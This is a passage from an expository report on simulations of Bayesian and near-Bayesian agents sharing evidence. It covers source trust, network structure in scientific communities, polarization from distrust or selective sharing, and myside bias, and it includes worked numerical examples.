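Part of the strategy is rational, because if you are unsure how reliable a source is, Bayes' rule requires an implausible report to lower your trust in it. The full Bayesian agent in the earlier table does this too. Olsson defends the opposite reactions of John and Mary by saying that rationality is a matter of internal coherence, so two people can start with different levels of trust without either being irrational. This is a fair defence of their starting points, but not of Laputa's updates, which give different answers when the same reports arrive in a different order.

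The strategy also brings little benefit to an agent on its own. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated an agent who hears ten reports from one source. Merdes and colleagues extended the test by varying the source's true reliability from 0 to 1, with 1,000 trials for each setting. When agents started at 0.50, those who updated their trust were hardly more accurate than those who kept it at 0.66. None of them coped with a source that was systematically wrong, because an agent that mildly trusts such a source at first treats its consistency as a sign of reliability and trusts it more.

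Updating trust helped more when agents knew beforehand how often claims of that kind were true. If 95% of such claims are true and a source keeps denying them, the source is probably unreliable. But when that rate was very high or very low, the agents relied so much on their expectations that they nearly ignored the reports, and with reliable sources they sometimes did worse than agents with fixed trust.

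Merdes and colleagues also criticise the full Bayesian alternative, arguing that it never really learns about a source because an agent who considers all the reports together uses only its original distribution over r. This seems overstated, because earlier reports do change how much later ones count. The first denial the agent receives halves its odds, while the third divides them by only 4/3.

Their other, stronger complaint is that the agent's original assumptions about reliability keep affecting its conclusions, however many reports arrive. Suppose Ruth became a full Bayesian agent and heard an endless stream of reports from her source, 60% of them denials. Her Beta(2,1) distribution makes a reliability of 60% (if the claim is false) one and a half times as likely as one of 40% (if it is true), but she started with odds of 9 to 1 for the claim, so her credence in it settles at 0.86. Acemoglu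 and colleagues' theorem describes this problem. More reports on the same question can't solve it, but checking the source on questions whose answers she can find out would.

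## Simulations of scientists who share experimental results

Since 2007, philosophers of science have simulated communities whose members share experimental results. Some of these communities still settle on the wrong answer or split into camps, although sharing data should remove much of the double counting that divided groups in the Laputa simulations. Laputa's agents tell one another only which side they favour, whereas scientists also publish their results, so a reader can count each experiment once, whatever its author believes.

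### How bad luck can end research

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* uses a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. Scientists choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which works either slightly more or slightly less often, say 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. In the simulations the new treatment is better, but the scientists don't know this. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is better. In every round, each scientist picks the treatment that looks better to them, gives it to a batch of patients, perhaps 1,000, and reports the results to their neighbours in the network. Everyone then applies Bayes' rule to all the results they have seen. They learn nothing from trials of the old treatment, because they already know how well it works.

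These scientists are simplified Bayesian agents because they draw no conclusions from a colleague's choice of treatment, even though that choice may reflect results they haven't seen. In a complete network, everyone sees every result, so each scientist still believes what a full Bayesian agent with the same prior would believe.

Researchers in a complete network can still abandon the better treatment. In Zollman's example, four researchers give the new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better. The two optimists test it, and each gets a mildly disappointing result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6. This happens 16% of the time even though the treatment is better. After the researchers share these results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now wants to test the new treatment, so the group gets no new evidence that could correct its mistake.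 If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have continued testing. This differs from the failure in herding models, where people have evidence that others can't see, because these researchers share all their results.

In a complete network, all the scientists see the same results, so their odds that the new treatment is better all change by the same factor. Research ends when the most optimistic scientist's odds fall below 1. Suppose that scientist starts with a belief of 0.90, or odds of 9. A run of results that brings those odds down to 1 is nine times as likely if the new treatment is worse as if it is better. Such a run is certain to come eventually if the treatment is worse, so its probability is about one in nine if the treatment is better. Averaged over random starting beliefs, the probability that n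 scientists abandon a better treatment is about 1/(n − 1), which is 11% for ten. Both estimates assume that each round of results moves beliefs only a little.

### Fewer links, slower and safer

Zollman simulated ten scientists testing a new treatment that works 50.1% of the time, in batches of 1,000 patients. A complete network, in which all the scientists share results with each other, settles on the better treatment in about 89% of runs. A ring, in which each scientist hears only from the two next to them, does so in about 97%. Zollman also tested a wheel, a ring with one member who exchanges results with everybody. It came between the other two in both reliability and speed, and the complete network was much the fastest.

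Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six scientists, 10,000 times each. The proportion of possible links present predicted a network's success better than any other common measure, with fewer links meaning more success. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists changed treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one scientist was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody testing it a round later. With fewer links, a run of misleadingly poor results discourages only a few scientists, and others keep testing the treatment long enough to correct the error.

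A network can also have too few links. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) describes random networks that split into unconnected groups. A group that has given up on the better option then gets no results from scientists still testing it, so the community can't reach agreement.

The arrangement of the links also matters, at least for speed. *Ignorance in Social Networks* compares networks of 64 scientists that all contain about 3% of the possible links. Among runs that reached the truth, a star, in which everyone else is linked only to one central scientist, took about 69,000 rounds on average, and a ring took about 109,000. Zollman had found that unequal numbers of links made no difference to reliability in small networks.

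### How far the result extends

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. The ring's advantage shrank quickly as the new treatment became more clearly superior. The table, which covers ten scientists with 1,000 patients each per round, shows why.

| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance that one scientist's batch points the wrong way | Advantage of the ring over the complete network |
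|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none |

When batches are this informative, a community rarely gets enough misleading results to abandon the better treatment. Larger communities are also less likely to abandon it, because they usually include someone optimistic enough to keep testing it. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues found that smaller batches increased the ring's advantage, and they found no setting in which the complete network was more reliable.

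Sparse networks help only when the problem is hard, the community is small or the batches of data are small. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to advise scientists to share less data exactly when data are scarce. They prefer other remedies, such as demanding more evidence before anyone abandons a treatment, or encouraging some scientists to keep testing an option that looks inferior. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the option they think worse. The ring performs better if they do this rarely, and the complete network performs better if they do it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this difference also disappeared in easier problems.

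These scientists update their beliefs correctly, and the problem comes from how they choose treatments. The most optimistic researcher in Zollman's example ends up giving the new treatment a 0.46 probability of being better. One more round of tests would therefore be only slightly worse for her patients on average, while abandoning the treatment could deprive all future patients of a better one. Bayes' rule doesn't tell her to stop testing as soon as that probability falls below one half. She stops because the model makes her consider only the next round. Far-sighted scientists might still test too little, as Zollman notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, because testing an apparently inferior option raises the same public goods problem as copying does.

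### Discounting data from people who disagree

In all these simulations, connected scientists eventually agree, rightly or wrongly, but real scientists sometimes don't. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, discuss the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors and many patients believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most doctors attribute the lasting symptoms to earlier damage or to other illnesses. Doctors on both sides treat patients and read the same papers, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

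O'Connor and Weatherall keep Bala and Goyal's model and let everyone see everyone's results. Their scientists, however, are unsure whether a colleague's reported result really occurred, and they doubt it more the further the colleague's belief is from their own. They update by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. Call the reported result E and the claim that the new treatment is better H. Then:

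new belief = P(H if E occurred) × q + P(H if E did not occur) × (1 − q)

Here q is the reader's probability that E occurred, after seeing the report. O'Connor and Weatherall set it like this:

q = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

The distance d is the gap between the two scientists' beliefs, m is the strength of mistrust, and P(E) is how probable the reader thought the result was before seeing the report. If the two beliefs are identical, q is 1 and the reader follows Bayes' rule. If d × m is 1 or more, q equals P(E), and the report changes nothing. Putting the second formula into the first gives a simpler version, for d × m up to 1:

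new belief = (1 − dm) × (belief after trusting the report fully) + dm × (old belief)

Suppose m is 2 and the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ruth starts with a credence of 0.60 that it works 60% of the time. She tests it on ten patients, seven recover, and her credence rises to 0.88. Tom starts at 0.30. If he fully trusted Ruth's result, he would move to 0.68, but because their starting credences differ by 0.30, he moves only 40% of the way, to 0.45. A second result like the first takes him just past 0.50, and he begins testing the treatment himself. If Tom had started at 0.20, the first result would have moved him only to 0.27. His credence would then differ from Ruth's by 0.61, and he would ignore all her later results.

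Two camps are stable if everyone in one has a credence above 0.99 and everyone in the other has a credence of 0.50 or less that is at least 1/m below every believer's. Credences can't differ by more than 1, so stable camps require m to be greater than 1. At m = 1.1, only people with credences below about 0.08 can be far enough from the believers to ignore their evidence. At m = 2, nearly everyone below 0.50 can be. O'Connor and Weatherall found similar results with other formulas, provided that scientists completely stop learning from colleagues beyond some distance.

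Across all of O'Connor and Weatherall's settings, 50% of runs ended in stable camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong treatment. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings are included. A single lasting dissenter was also enough for a run to count as polarised. The effect of mistrust on accuracy is more informative. As m rose, a larger share of the community ended up favouring the worse treatment. Accuracy suffered even more, on average, when scientists treated reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion, which drove the sceptics' credences below 0.01.

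Milder mistrust only delays agreement, but the delay can be long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports simulations of 16 scientists with small batches and a success rate of 50.1%. Runs that reached the truth took an average of 5,121 rounds with full trust and 14,649 with milder mistrust (m = 1).

Bayes' rule can justify each of these updates if the scientist reading the result has certain suspicions about it. Suppose Tom thinks there is a probability of dm that Ruth invented her result, and that invented results would look just like the ones he expected. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the new belief in the formula. O'Connor and Weatherall make the same point more generally. But everyone in the simulation reports honestly, so Tom's suspicion is false, and he never looks for evidence that might correct it. He is a simplified Bayesian agent who gives good evidence too little weight.

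### How unrelated beliefs become bundled

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about other, seemingly unrelated subjects. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extend the model to explore how this could happen. Their scientists work on two or three unrelated questions, and the distance between two scientists is the straight-line distance between their beliefs on all of them. Two scientists who both hold a belief of 0.70 about a new crop, but hold beliefs of 0 and 1 about a vaccine, are a distance of 1 apart. At m = 1 they ignore each other's crop data, although they agree about the crop.

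In one set of runs, half the community started certain that a claim was true and the other half certain that it was false. When the community also split over a new question, the new split tended to follow the old one. Chance determined which camp took which side. Weatherall and O'Connor add that the original claim could also represent political party or some other identity that affects whom people trust.

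In other runs, scientists began with random beliefs about every question, and factions still formed. Beliefs on different questions were more closely correlated than in runs where scientists set their trust in others separately for each question. The largest possible distance between two scientists' beliefs also increases with the number of questions. With two questions it is 1.41, so stable camps become possible once m exceeds 0.71. At high levels of mistrust, the community split into four camps, one for each combination of answers, which lowered the correlation between the two beliefs.

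True beliefs generally became rarer as mistrust grew, because the false camps grew towards half the population. But in one case, where half the community started out certain about one question, raising m from 0 to 0.71 slightly increased the share of true beliefs about the other. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that such mild mistrust, like a sparse network, slows learning without preventing eventual agreement.

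The simulations show that groups can come to share bundles of beliefs without a common ideology. They don't show that real factions form this way, and Weatherall and O'Connor claim only that it is possible. They accept that ideology and personality may also contribute.

Zack Davis (2020), in *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, rebuilt the model and got similar results. In a run with 200 agents and three questions, some agents found the truth about all three, while others formed factions that were each wrong about at least one. Davis's rule for discounting reports is the same as the simplified formula above, although it looks simpler.

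Davis objects to Weatherall and O'Connor's conclusion that discounting distant colleagues is defensible for an individual but harmful to the community. Davis argues that the agents go wrong because their trust doesn't match how trustworthy their colleagues are. This seems right, because the sceptic who stops listening to Ruth loses accuracy himself, whatever happens to the group. Greaves and Wallace's theorem supports following Bayes' rule on any evidence one has really received, and in this model every report is real evidence.

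A commenter on Davis's post adds that the rule's result, like that of Laputa's, depends on the order in which reports arrive. Suppose an undecided reader moves only halfway towards each report. A favourable report with a likelihood ratio of 4, followed by an equally strong unfavourable one, leaves the reader's credence at 0.48. The reverse order leaves it at 0.52.

### Trusting the data but reading it differently

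Simulated scientists can also divide when they all see every experiment and accept the data as genuine. This happens in a 2023 simulation because the scientists disagree about what the hypothesis predicts, and so about how strongly the data support it.

Suppose a true hypothesis implies that 50% of samples will test positive, and its rival implies 70%. Ruth knows both figures. Tom has the right figure for the rival but thinks the hypothesis implies 80%. Both start with a credence of 0.50 in the hypothesis and see a series of samples, half of them positive. Tom takes this as evidence for the rival, because 50% is closer to 70% than to 80%. After four samples, Ruth's credence is 0.59 and Tom's is 0.37. After 100, Ruth's is above 0.999 and Tom's is below 0.001.

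In the simulation, scientists can correct such mistakes by talking. After each experiment, everyone averages their figure for the hypothesis with those of colleagues whose figures and beliefs are both close enough to theirs, and then reinterprets all the past data. Across all settings, 78% of runs ended with everyone accepting the true hypothesis. Agreement on the false one was rare, so most of the other runs ended with the scientists divided.

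Larger experiments sometimes made agreement on the truth less likely, mainly when scientists would discuss their figures only with people whose figures were close to theirs. The largest difference they would accept was set between 0.2 and 0.4. Ruth's and Tom's figures are 0.3 apart. After four samples, their beliefs are still close enough that they might discuss their figures, and Tom might then correct his. After 100 samples, each is certain that the other is wrong, so they never discuss them. With smaller experiments, agreement took longer, and in some settings whole communities were more likely to accept the false hypothesis.

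Discussion helps in this model partly because the scientists' initial figures are, by design, spread evenly around the correct one, so averaging them tends to bring everyone closer to the truth. If most of a field had made the same mistake, discussion could spread it.

Tom is again a simplified Bayesian agent because he never doubts his own figure. After 100 samples with 50 positives, neither 70% nor 80% fits the data. A full Bayesian agent who was sure that the rival hypothesis predicted 70%, but unsure what the hypothesis itself predicted, would reject the rival. Uncertainty about both figures would be harder to resolve, as the theorems on likelihoods showed.

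### When distance is a good reason for distrust

O'Connor and Weatherall defend the caution of their simulated scientists, but don't call it fully rational. People can't directly observe how reliable a colleague is, so they must judge by whether the colleague has been right before, and their own beliefs are their best guide to that. For example, if your uncle believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura, you have some reason to doubt the documents he offers you about a politician.

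Discounting results from colleagues who disagree with you makes sense when the disagreement comes from carelessness, bad methods or dishonesty, because the same fault may affect their next report. In the simulations, disagreement comes from random starting beliefs and lucky or unlucky results. The distance between two scientists' beliefs is therefore no guide to the quality of their data, and the best policy is to trust every result fully. Discounting is especially harmful here because only scientists who think the new treatment is better ever test it, so sceptics discount the only people who can show them that they are wrong.

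O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists discount an enthusiast's failures and successes by the same proportion. Even a reader with good reason to suspect bias shouldn't do this, because someone who thinks enthusiasts exaggerate their successes should find an enthusiast's report of failure especially convincing.

Distrust can help when some sources mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall cite the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which American tobacco companies set up in 1954, supposedly to study the effects of smoking. It selectively publicised misleading results. They also describe a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one agent tests only the worse option and reports inflated success rates. The other scientists do better if they can learn to give less weight to sources whose evidence looks very unlikely to them, although the biased agent still persuades some of them.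 These scientists judge a source by its results, as Laputa's agents judge a speaker by what they say, rather than by how far the source's beliefs are from their own.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a better test: distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from what most other sources report. This test would give a scientist no reason to doubt an honest enthusiast whose success rates match everyone else's. It could still fail if most sources shared a bias or only one laboratory had studied the question.

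The problem is harder when everyone shades their results a little towards what they already believe. A commenter on Davis's post argues that discounting distant colleagues might then do better than trusting everyone, which could lead the community to whichever answer was more popular at the start. The commenter suspects that safer strategies exist but work slowly, and that none would succeed if the bias were large compared with the evidence. Nobody in that discussion tested these guesses.

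O'Connor and Weatherall propose that a neutral group of researchers review the evidence in the Lyme dispute, hoping that both sides would trust people closer to their own views. In their model, with m = 2, a group with credence 0.60 could influence both a sceptic at 0.27 and believers at 0.99. But if the group's own findings raised its credence above 0.77 before the sceptic's had changed, the sceptic would stop listening to the group too.

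## Simulations of agents who pass arguments and evidence to one another

Laputa's agents exchange only verdicts, and the simulated scientists exchange results from one kind of experiment. Real debates involve many arguments of varying strength, and each person has heard only some of them. Several recent simulations let agents pass on separate pieces of evidence, each labelled so that an agent who hears it twice counts it once. But agents still choose which evidence to pass on, and their choices can mislead their listeners.

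### A simulated world that supplies the evidence

*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents a program called NormAN (Normative Argument Exchange across Networks). Each simulation is built on a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how facts influence one another, with a probability for each influence. In one of the ready-made networks, smoking makes lung cancer more likely, and lung cancer makes a positive X-ray and shortness of breath more likely. The program first decides whether an imaginary patient has cancer, then draws the other facts at random with the probabilities that the network implies. These facts are the evidence that agents can discover. They include negative facts, such as that the patient doesn't smoke, which lowers the probability of cancer.

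The network also allows for connections between pieces of evidence. Bronchitis can cause breathlessness, for example, so breathlessness is weaker evidence of cancer in a patient known to have bronchitis. An agent who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence would miss this.

All agents start with the same prior and a correct copy of the Bayesian network, so two agents with the same evidence always hold the same belief. In each round, an agent may look up a new fact and may pass one fact to its neighbours. It calculates its belief from all the facts it has collected, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter, unlike in Laputa.

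Assaad and colleagues compare three rules for choosing what to pass on. Under the random rule, an agent picks at random from the facts it holds. Under the recency rule, it usually picks the one it heard last. Under the impact rule, it picks the fact that most strongly supports the side it currently favours, measured by how far that fact alone would move someone from the prior. They use the pooled posterior as the benchmark and call it the "optimal posterior".

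They first used NormAN to study group shift. The network for this study allows three arguments for a claim and three equally strong arguments against it. Even so, most groups that leaned one way at the start leaned further that way after 25 rounds. Although the possible arguments are balanced, most simulated worlds contain more evidence on one side, because strong evidence for a true claim is more likely to exist than equally strong evidence against it. Groups therefore usually lean towards that side at first, and sharing the evidence moves them further.

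The shift was sharper in larger groups, where the available evidence came up sooner, and weaker in networks with few links. The shift does not require conformity or bias. An earlier model by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache also produced group shift from the exchange of arguments, but they chose how many arguments each side had, whereas NormAN explains why one side should have more.

### Sharing only one's strongest evidence

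Assaad and Hahn (2024) use NormAN to study divergence in *Rational Polarization*, which shares its title with Dorst's paper. They call this "group polarization", but they measure how far apart beliefs end up, not whether the group shifts. Their 50 agents form a ring, and each talks to between 0 and 48 of its nearest neighbours. Ten random agents start with one piece of evidence each, and the others start with none. Five pieces favour the claim and five count against it. The strongest would move an undecided agent's belief in the claim to 0.90 or 0.10. Assaad and Hahn also vary the strength of the evidence, so that the pooled posterior ranges from 0.50 to 0.99.

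Under the random and recency rules, all agents in every connected network ended at the pooled posterior, but under the impact rule their beliefs often ended up far apart because they stopped telling one another anything new.

A case with two people shows why more links help. Tom has one fact for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 9, and one against it, with a ratio of 1/4, so his credence in the claim is 0.69. Ruth has no evidence. Tom leans towards the claim, so he tells Ruth only the first fact, which raises her credence to 0.90. He will keep repeating that fact, and she will ignore the repetitions. She would hear the second fact only if Tom changed sides or if another neighbour used it to argue against the claim.

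Beliefs diverged most when each agent had only two neighbours and the evidence was evenly balanced. Their standard deviation then averaged 0.32, out of a possible 0.5, and they covered about nine-tenths of the scale. With 48 neighbours and nearly conclusive evidence, the standard deviation was only 0.01. Agents usually settled on scattered intermediate beliefs instead of forming two camps certain of opposite answers. Assaad and Hahn think this is more realistic than the extreme beliefs in Laputa's simulations, which seems right for many everyday disagreements.

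Agents could agree without being accurate. When the evidence was perfectly balanced, agents who shared all of it agreed on a probability of 0.50, although the claim was true. Their squared error was 0.25, as if they had learned nothing. If agents who shared only their strongest evidence also averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.32, their average individual squared error would be about 0.35.

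Assaad and Hahn argue that people can't share everything they know about a complicated subject, so it is reasonable to choose the best evidence. Bayes' rule covers how people should respond to evidence, not which evidence they should pass on. This is a good defence of the speakers, but it doesn't settle whether their listeners respond rationally.

In *Multi-Option Polarization* (2025), Assaad extends the model to questions with up to ten possible answers, such as which of several suspects committed a crime. As the number of options grew, agents became more likely to favour different ones, but their beliefs about any single option moved closer together. Suppose each piece of evidence is twice as likely if the option it supports is correct as if any other is. An agent with one piece of evidence gives its favoured option a probability of 0.67 when there are two options and 0.22 when there are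 eight. Two agents with evidence for different options therefore assign closer probabilities to each option when there are eight.

The measures explain part of this result. Assaad measures the diversity of opinion by the chance that two random agents favour different options. In a large group, that chance can't exceed 0.5 with two options but can reach 0.9 with ten. Adding options also leaves less room for disagreement about each one, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Still, a survey of only which option people preferred would show more division than a survey of how confident they were.

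### More evidence among like-minded people

Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* that letting agents share more can fail to reduce divergence when they mostly talk to others who agree with them. They simulated 100 agents who start with a credence of 0.50 and receive one signal each. Signals vary in reliability, and agents know how reliable each one is. The average signal is right 59% of the time, so typically about 41 agents start out leaning the wrong way. Someone who saw all 100 signals would favour the truth about 98% of the time.

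One of the two things Stein and colleagues varied was homophily, the tendency to interact with people who hold similar views. The similarity of two agents is 1 minus the difference between their beliefs, and their chance of meeting is proportional to that similarity raised to the power h. If h is 0, all meetings are equally likely. If h is 10, an agent with a belief of 0.40 is about nine times as likely to meet a particular agent at 0.40 as a particular agent at 0.60, and an agent at 0.10 almost never meets one at 0.90.

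The other factor was how many signals a sender can pass on at each meeting. The sender divides these between the two sides in proportion to its belief, choosing its most reliable signals for each. For example, an agent that can send ten signals and believes the claim with probability 0.80 sends its best eight for the claim and its best two against. The receiver adds any it didn't already have and updates by Bayes' rule.

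In sample runs, nearly everyone found the truth when agents could pass on many signals and mixed freely. When they could pass on many signals but mostly met similar people, they split into two camps at opposite extremes, and their average belief was furthest from the truth. When they could pass on only a few signals, the results were middling at every level of homophily.

Stein and colleagues then ran 70,000 simulations and measured each agent's gain, which is how far it moved from its starting belief towards certainty in the truth, as a share of the full distance. An agent who goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has a gain of one half. The table shows how the average gain depended on the two settings. The first two columns give the change in average gain, in standard deviations, when that column's setting rises by one standard deviation. The third column shows how much a rise in one setting changes the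 effect of the other.

| Agents | More signals per meeting | More homophily | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.22 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Those who start out right | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Those who start out wrong | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.17 |

More exchange helps on average, and homophily hurts. The negative figures in the last column mean that more exchange helps less when homophily is high. For the whole population, the benefit of more signals falls from 0.22 at average homophily to 0.06 at one standard deviation above average. For agents who start out wrong, it falls to zero, because the people they meet mostly hold evidence for the same mistake, even though these agents have the most to learn. The gap between the two groups therefore grew with homophily, and grew further when agents could also exchange more.

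By these figures, more exchange lowers the whole population's gain only when homophily is about 1.4 standard deviations or more above average, which is probably near the top of the range Stein and colleagues tested. Their regressions are linear, so they may understate the harm at the extremes. Even so, the case for limiting how much people can share rests on the most segregated settings. Average gains were rarely zero even in those settings, so the agents usually benefited from talking.

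The pattern remained when Stein and colleagues changed the population size, let agents broadcast to several others at once, or made agents more likely to reject evidence from another social group. It was weaker when the signals were better. Agents get no new evidence from the world once they start talking, so only outsiders can correct a mistaken camp, and its members seldom meet them.

### Evidence that the sender leaves out

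Selective sharing can mislead listeners even when they count every signal once and weigh it correctly. Suppose Ruth has seen three 60% signals for a claim and two against it, so she is at 0.60. If she passes on all five, a neutral Tom also moves to 0.60. If she passes on only the three that favour the claim, he moves to 0.77 and is more confident than Ruth despite having less evidence.

The senders in Stein and colleagues' main simulations are fairer than this, since they pass on signals for both sides. But they choose the proportion for each side according to their belief, which is usually more extreme than the proportion in their evidence. Suppose Ruth has twelve 60% signals for the claim and seven against. Only 63% of her signals favour the claim, but together they give her a belief of 0.88. With room for ten signals, she sends nine for and one against, which raises Tom's belief from neutral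 to 0.96. When Tom passes on signals in turn, his selection will be even more one-sided. Stein and colleagues describe this feedback. They also tried senders who share only evidence for their own side, and found mostly similar results.

They describe their agents as having "perfect information-processing abilities", but the agents are simplified Bayesians, because they update only on the signals they receive and infer nothing from the absence of others. If Tom were fully Bayesian and knew that Ruth had seen five signals and would pass on only the favourable ones, he would allow for the two she withheld, as in the earlier example of a selective friend, and move to 0.60. If he thought it equally likely that she had seen three signals or five, he would move to 0.66.

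He could learn even more from a sender who follows Stein and colleagues' rule. From nine signals for the claim and one against, he could infer that Ruth's belief is near 0.9. Her belief sums up all her evidence, so if he has none of his own, he should adopt it instead of moving to 0.96. Full Bayesian agents with correct priors also can't often become certain of opposite answers, for the reason given in the discussion of Laputa. The crowds that free information disrupts are Bayesian only in the simplified sense.

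Taking evidence at face value is harmless if the sender's choice of what to share doesn't depend on the evidence left out, as under NormAN's random rule. Under the impact rule the choice does depend on it, and the resulting error can be in either direction. Suppose Tom knows the results of three independent tests of a claim, one right 90% of the time and two right 80% of the time. He tells Ruth only the strongest result on the side he favours. Ruth initially gives the claim a probability of 0.50 and knows that Tom has seen all three results.

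| What Tom tells Ruth | Her belief if she takes it at face value | Her belief if she is a full Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% test was positive | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| An 80% test was negative | 0.20 | 0.36 |

If Tom reports that the best test was positive, he must lean towards the claim overall, so the two weaker tests can't both have been negative. This makes the claim more likely than that result alone suggests. If he reports a negative result from a weaker test, the best test must have been positive, or he would have reported that one instead. Since he still leans against the claim, both weaker tests must have been negative, so Ruth can work out all three results. NormAN's agents don't reason this way. They are better informed than Laputa's agents and never double count, but under the impact rule they are still simplified Bayesian agents.

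### Friends who share only one side

People rarely know exactly how much evidence a friend has seen. Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023) show in *Learning from Shared News* that even a small mistake about this can make people certain of opposite conclusions, however much evidence they receive. In their model, each person may receive a new signal in every period and may share it with friends. Some friends share every signal, while others, whom Bowen and colleagues call dogmatic, share only signals that favour one side. Everyone knows which friends are dogmatic.

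This selective sharing does no systematic harm if people know how often their friends receive signals, because they then interpret silence correctly and learn the truth in the long run. Bowen and colleagues assume instead that people underestimate how often their friends receive signals. People are then too quick to conclude that a silent friend has no news, when the friend may have withheld unwelcome news.

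Suppose a claim is false, signals are right 60% of the time, and each person receives one in 80% of periods. Ruth has a friend who shares only signals in favour of the claim. The friend shares one in 32% of periods, and each multiplies Ruth's odds by 1.5. In the other 68% the friend is silent, and Ruth should multiply her odds by 0.76 each time. If she thinks the friend receives signals in only half of all periods, she multiplies by 0.875 instead. Over many periods, this mistake raises her odds on the false claim when they should fall.

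Ruth's own signals pull her back towards the truth, strongly enough to outweigh one such friend but not two. With two, she slowly becomes certain of the false claim, even though she never stops receiving honest first-hand evidence. Tom, who has two friends on the other side, becomes certain that the claim is false, and would do so even if it were true. One friend who shares everything would be enough to prevent either mistake, and so would signals that were right 65% of the time.

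Bowen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a person misreads silence even slightly and their dogmatic friends mostly favour one side, the person learns the truth when signals are good enough, but otherwise becomes certain of that side, whatever the truth. The signal quality needed is higher for people who misread silence more or whose friends are more one-sided, and lower for people with more friends who share everything.

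In this model, better information can increase divergence, because if most people are wrong, correcting some of them divides the population more evenly. Having more friends can also increase divergence if the share of dogmatic ones stays the same. Fake news polarises people only if they misread selective sharing. Bowen and colleagues suggest news aggregators as a remedy, since a summary of many reports can be more reliable than any single report, even if it loses some detail.

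One simulation study modelled American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so. In the simulations, slightly one-sided groups of friends and a modest misreading of silence were enough to reproduce this split. This shows that the explanation is possible, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is correct, because the model can be adjusted to fit the two trends. Democrats and Republicans also followed different politicians and news outlets, which may have contributed to the split.

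The model also depends on people never discovering their mistake. If Ruth had a friend who shared everything, she could see that this friend had news in 80% of periods, not the half she assumes. An agent who was unsure how often friends receive signals would learn the rate from such a friend and come to interpret silence correctly. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold if agents learned in this way. They defend the assumption by citing experiments in which people continued to neglect missing evidence even after reminders and feedback.

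### Weighing arguments by one's own beliefs

The agents described so far in this section may miss evidence, but they correctly weigh the evidence they receive. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, instead study myside bias, the tendency to overrate arguments that support one's own view and underrate those that oppose it. An agent in their model who leans towards a claim distorts the likelihood ratio of every argument about it. Written with the likelihood ratio as defined in this report, their formula becomes:

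perceived likelihood ratio = actual likelihood ratio × (1 + oᵞ) / 2

Here o is the agent's odds on the claim, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the bias. An agent who leans against the claim divides by the same quantity, calculated from the odds against. An undecided agent has odds of 1 and so has no bias.

Suppose γ is 0.5. Ruth gives the claim a probability of 0.90, so her odds are 9 and she doubles every likelihood ratio. Tom gives it 0.10 and halves every ratio. Both hear an argument for the claim with a ratio of 1.5. Ruth treats the ratio as 3 and moves to 0.96, while Tom treats it as 0.75 and falls to 0.08, which is opposite updating. A weak enough argument against the claim also makes Ruth more confident. For example, she doubles a ratio of 1/1.5 to 1.33.

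The order in which an agent hears arguments also affects its final belief. If an undecided agent hears an argument with a ratio of 4 and then one with a ratio of 1/4, its belief ends at 0.60. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.40.

Baccini and colleagues argue that this bias can be rational. In their account, an agent who hears an argument checks whether the claim fits its background beliefs, then updates on both the argument and the result of that check. With suitable probabilities, Bayes' rule gives exactly their formula.

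This defence has a serious problem, because the agent's prior already reflects its background beliefs and the extra factor depends only on how confident the agent is, not on what the argument says. An agent at 0.60 who heard ten irrelevant arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1, would end above 0.99 because it would count its own opinion as new evidence ten times. The agent could also predict this rise, whereas a full Bayesian agent can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. The formula may describe how people react to arguments, but it treats them as simplified Bayesian agents who double count what they remember.

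Baccini and colleagues then simulated discussions in groups of 11 to 501 agents. The agents started with random degrees of belief in the true answer, averaging more than 0.50. In each round, one agent gave an argument for the side it favoured and everyone else updated. Before discussion, the majority was right in about 84% of groups. When all agents had the same strength of bias, discussion always lowered this share. Without any bias, the share fell to 65% in groups of 11 and to 52% in groups of 501.

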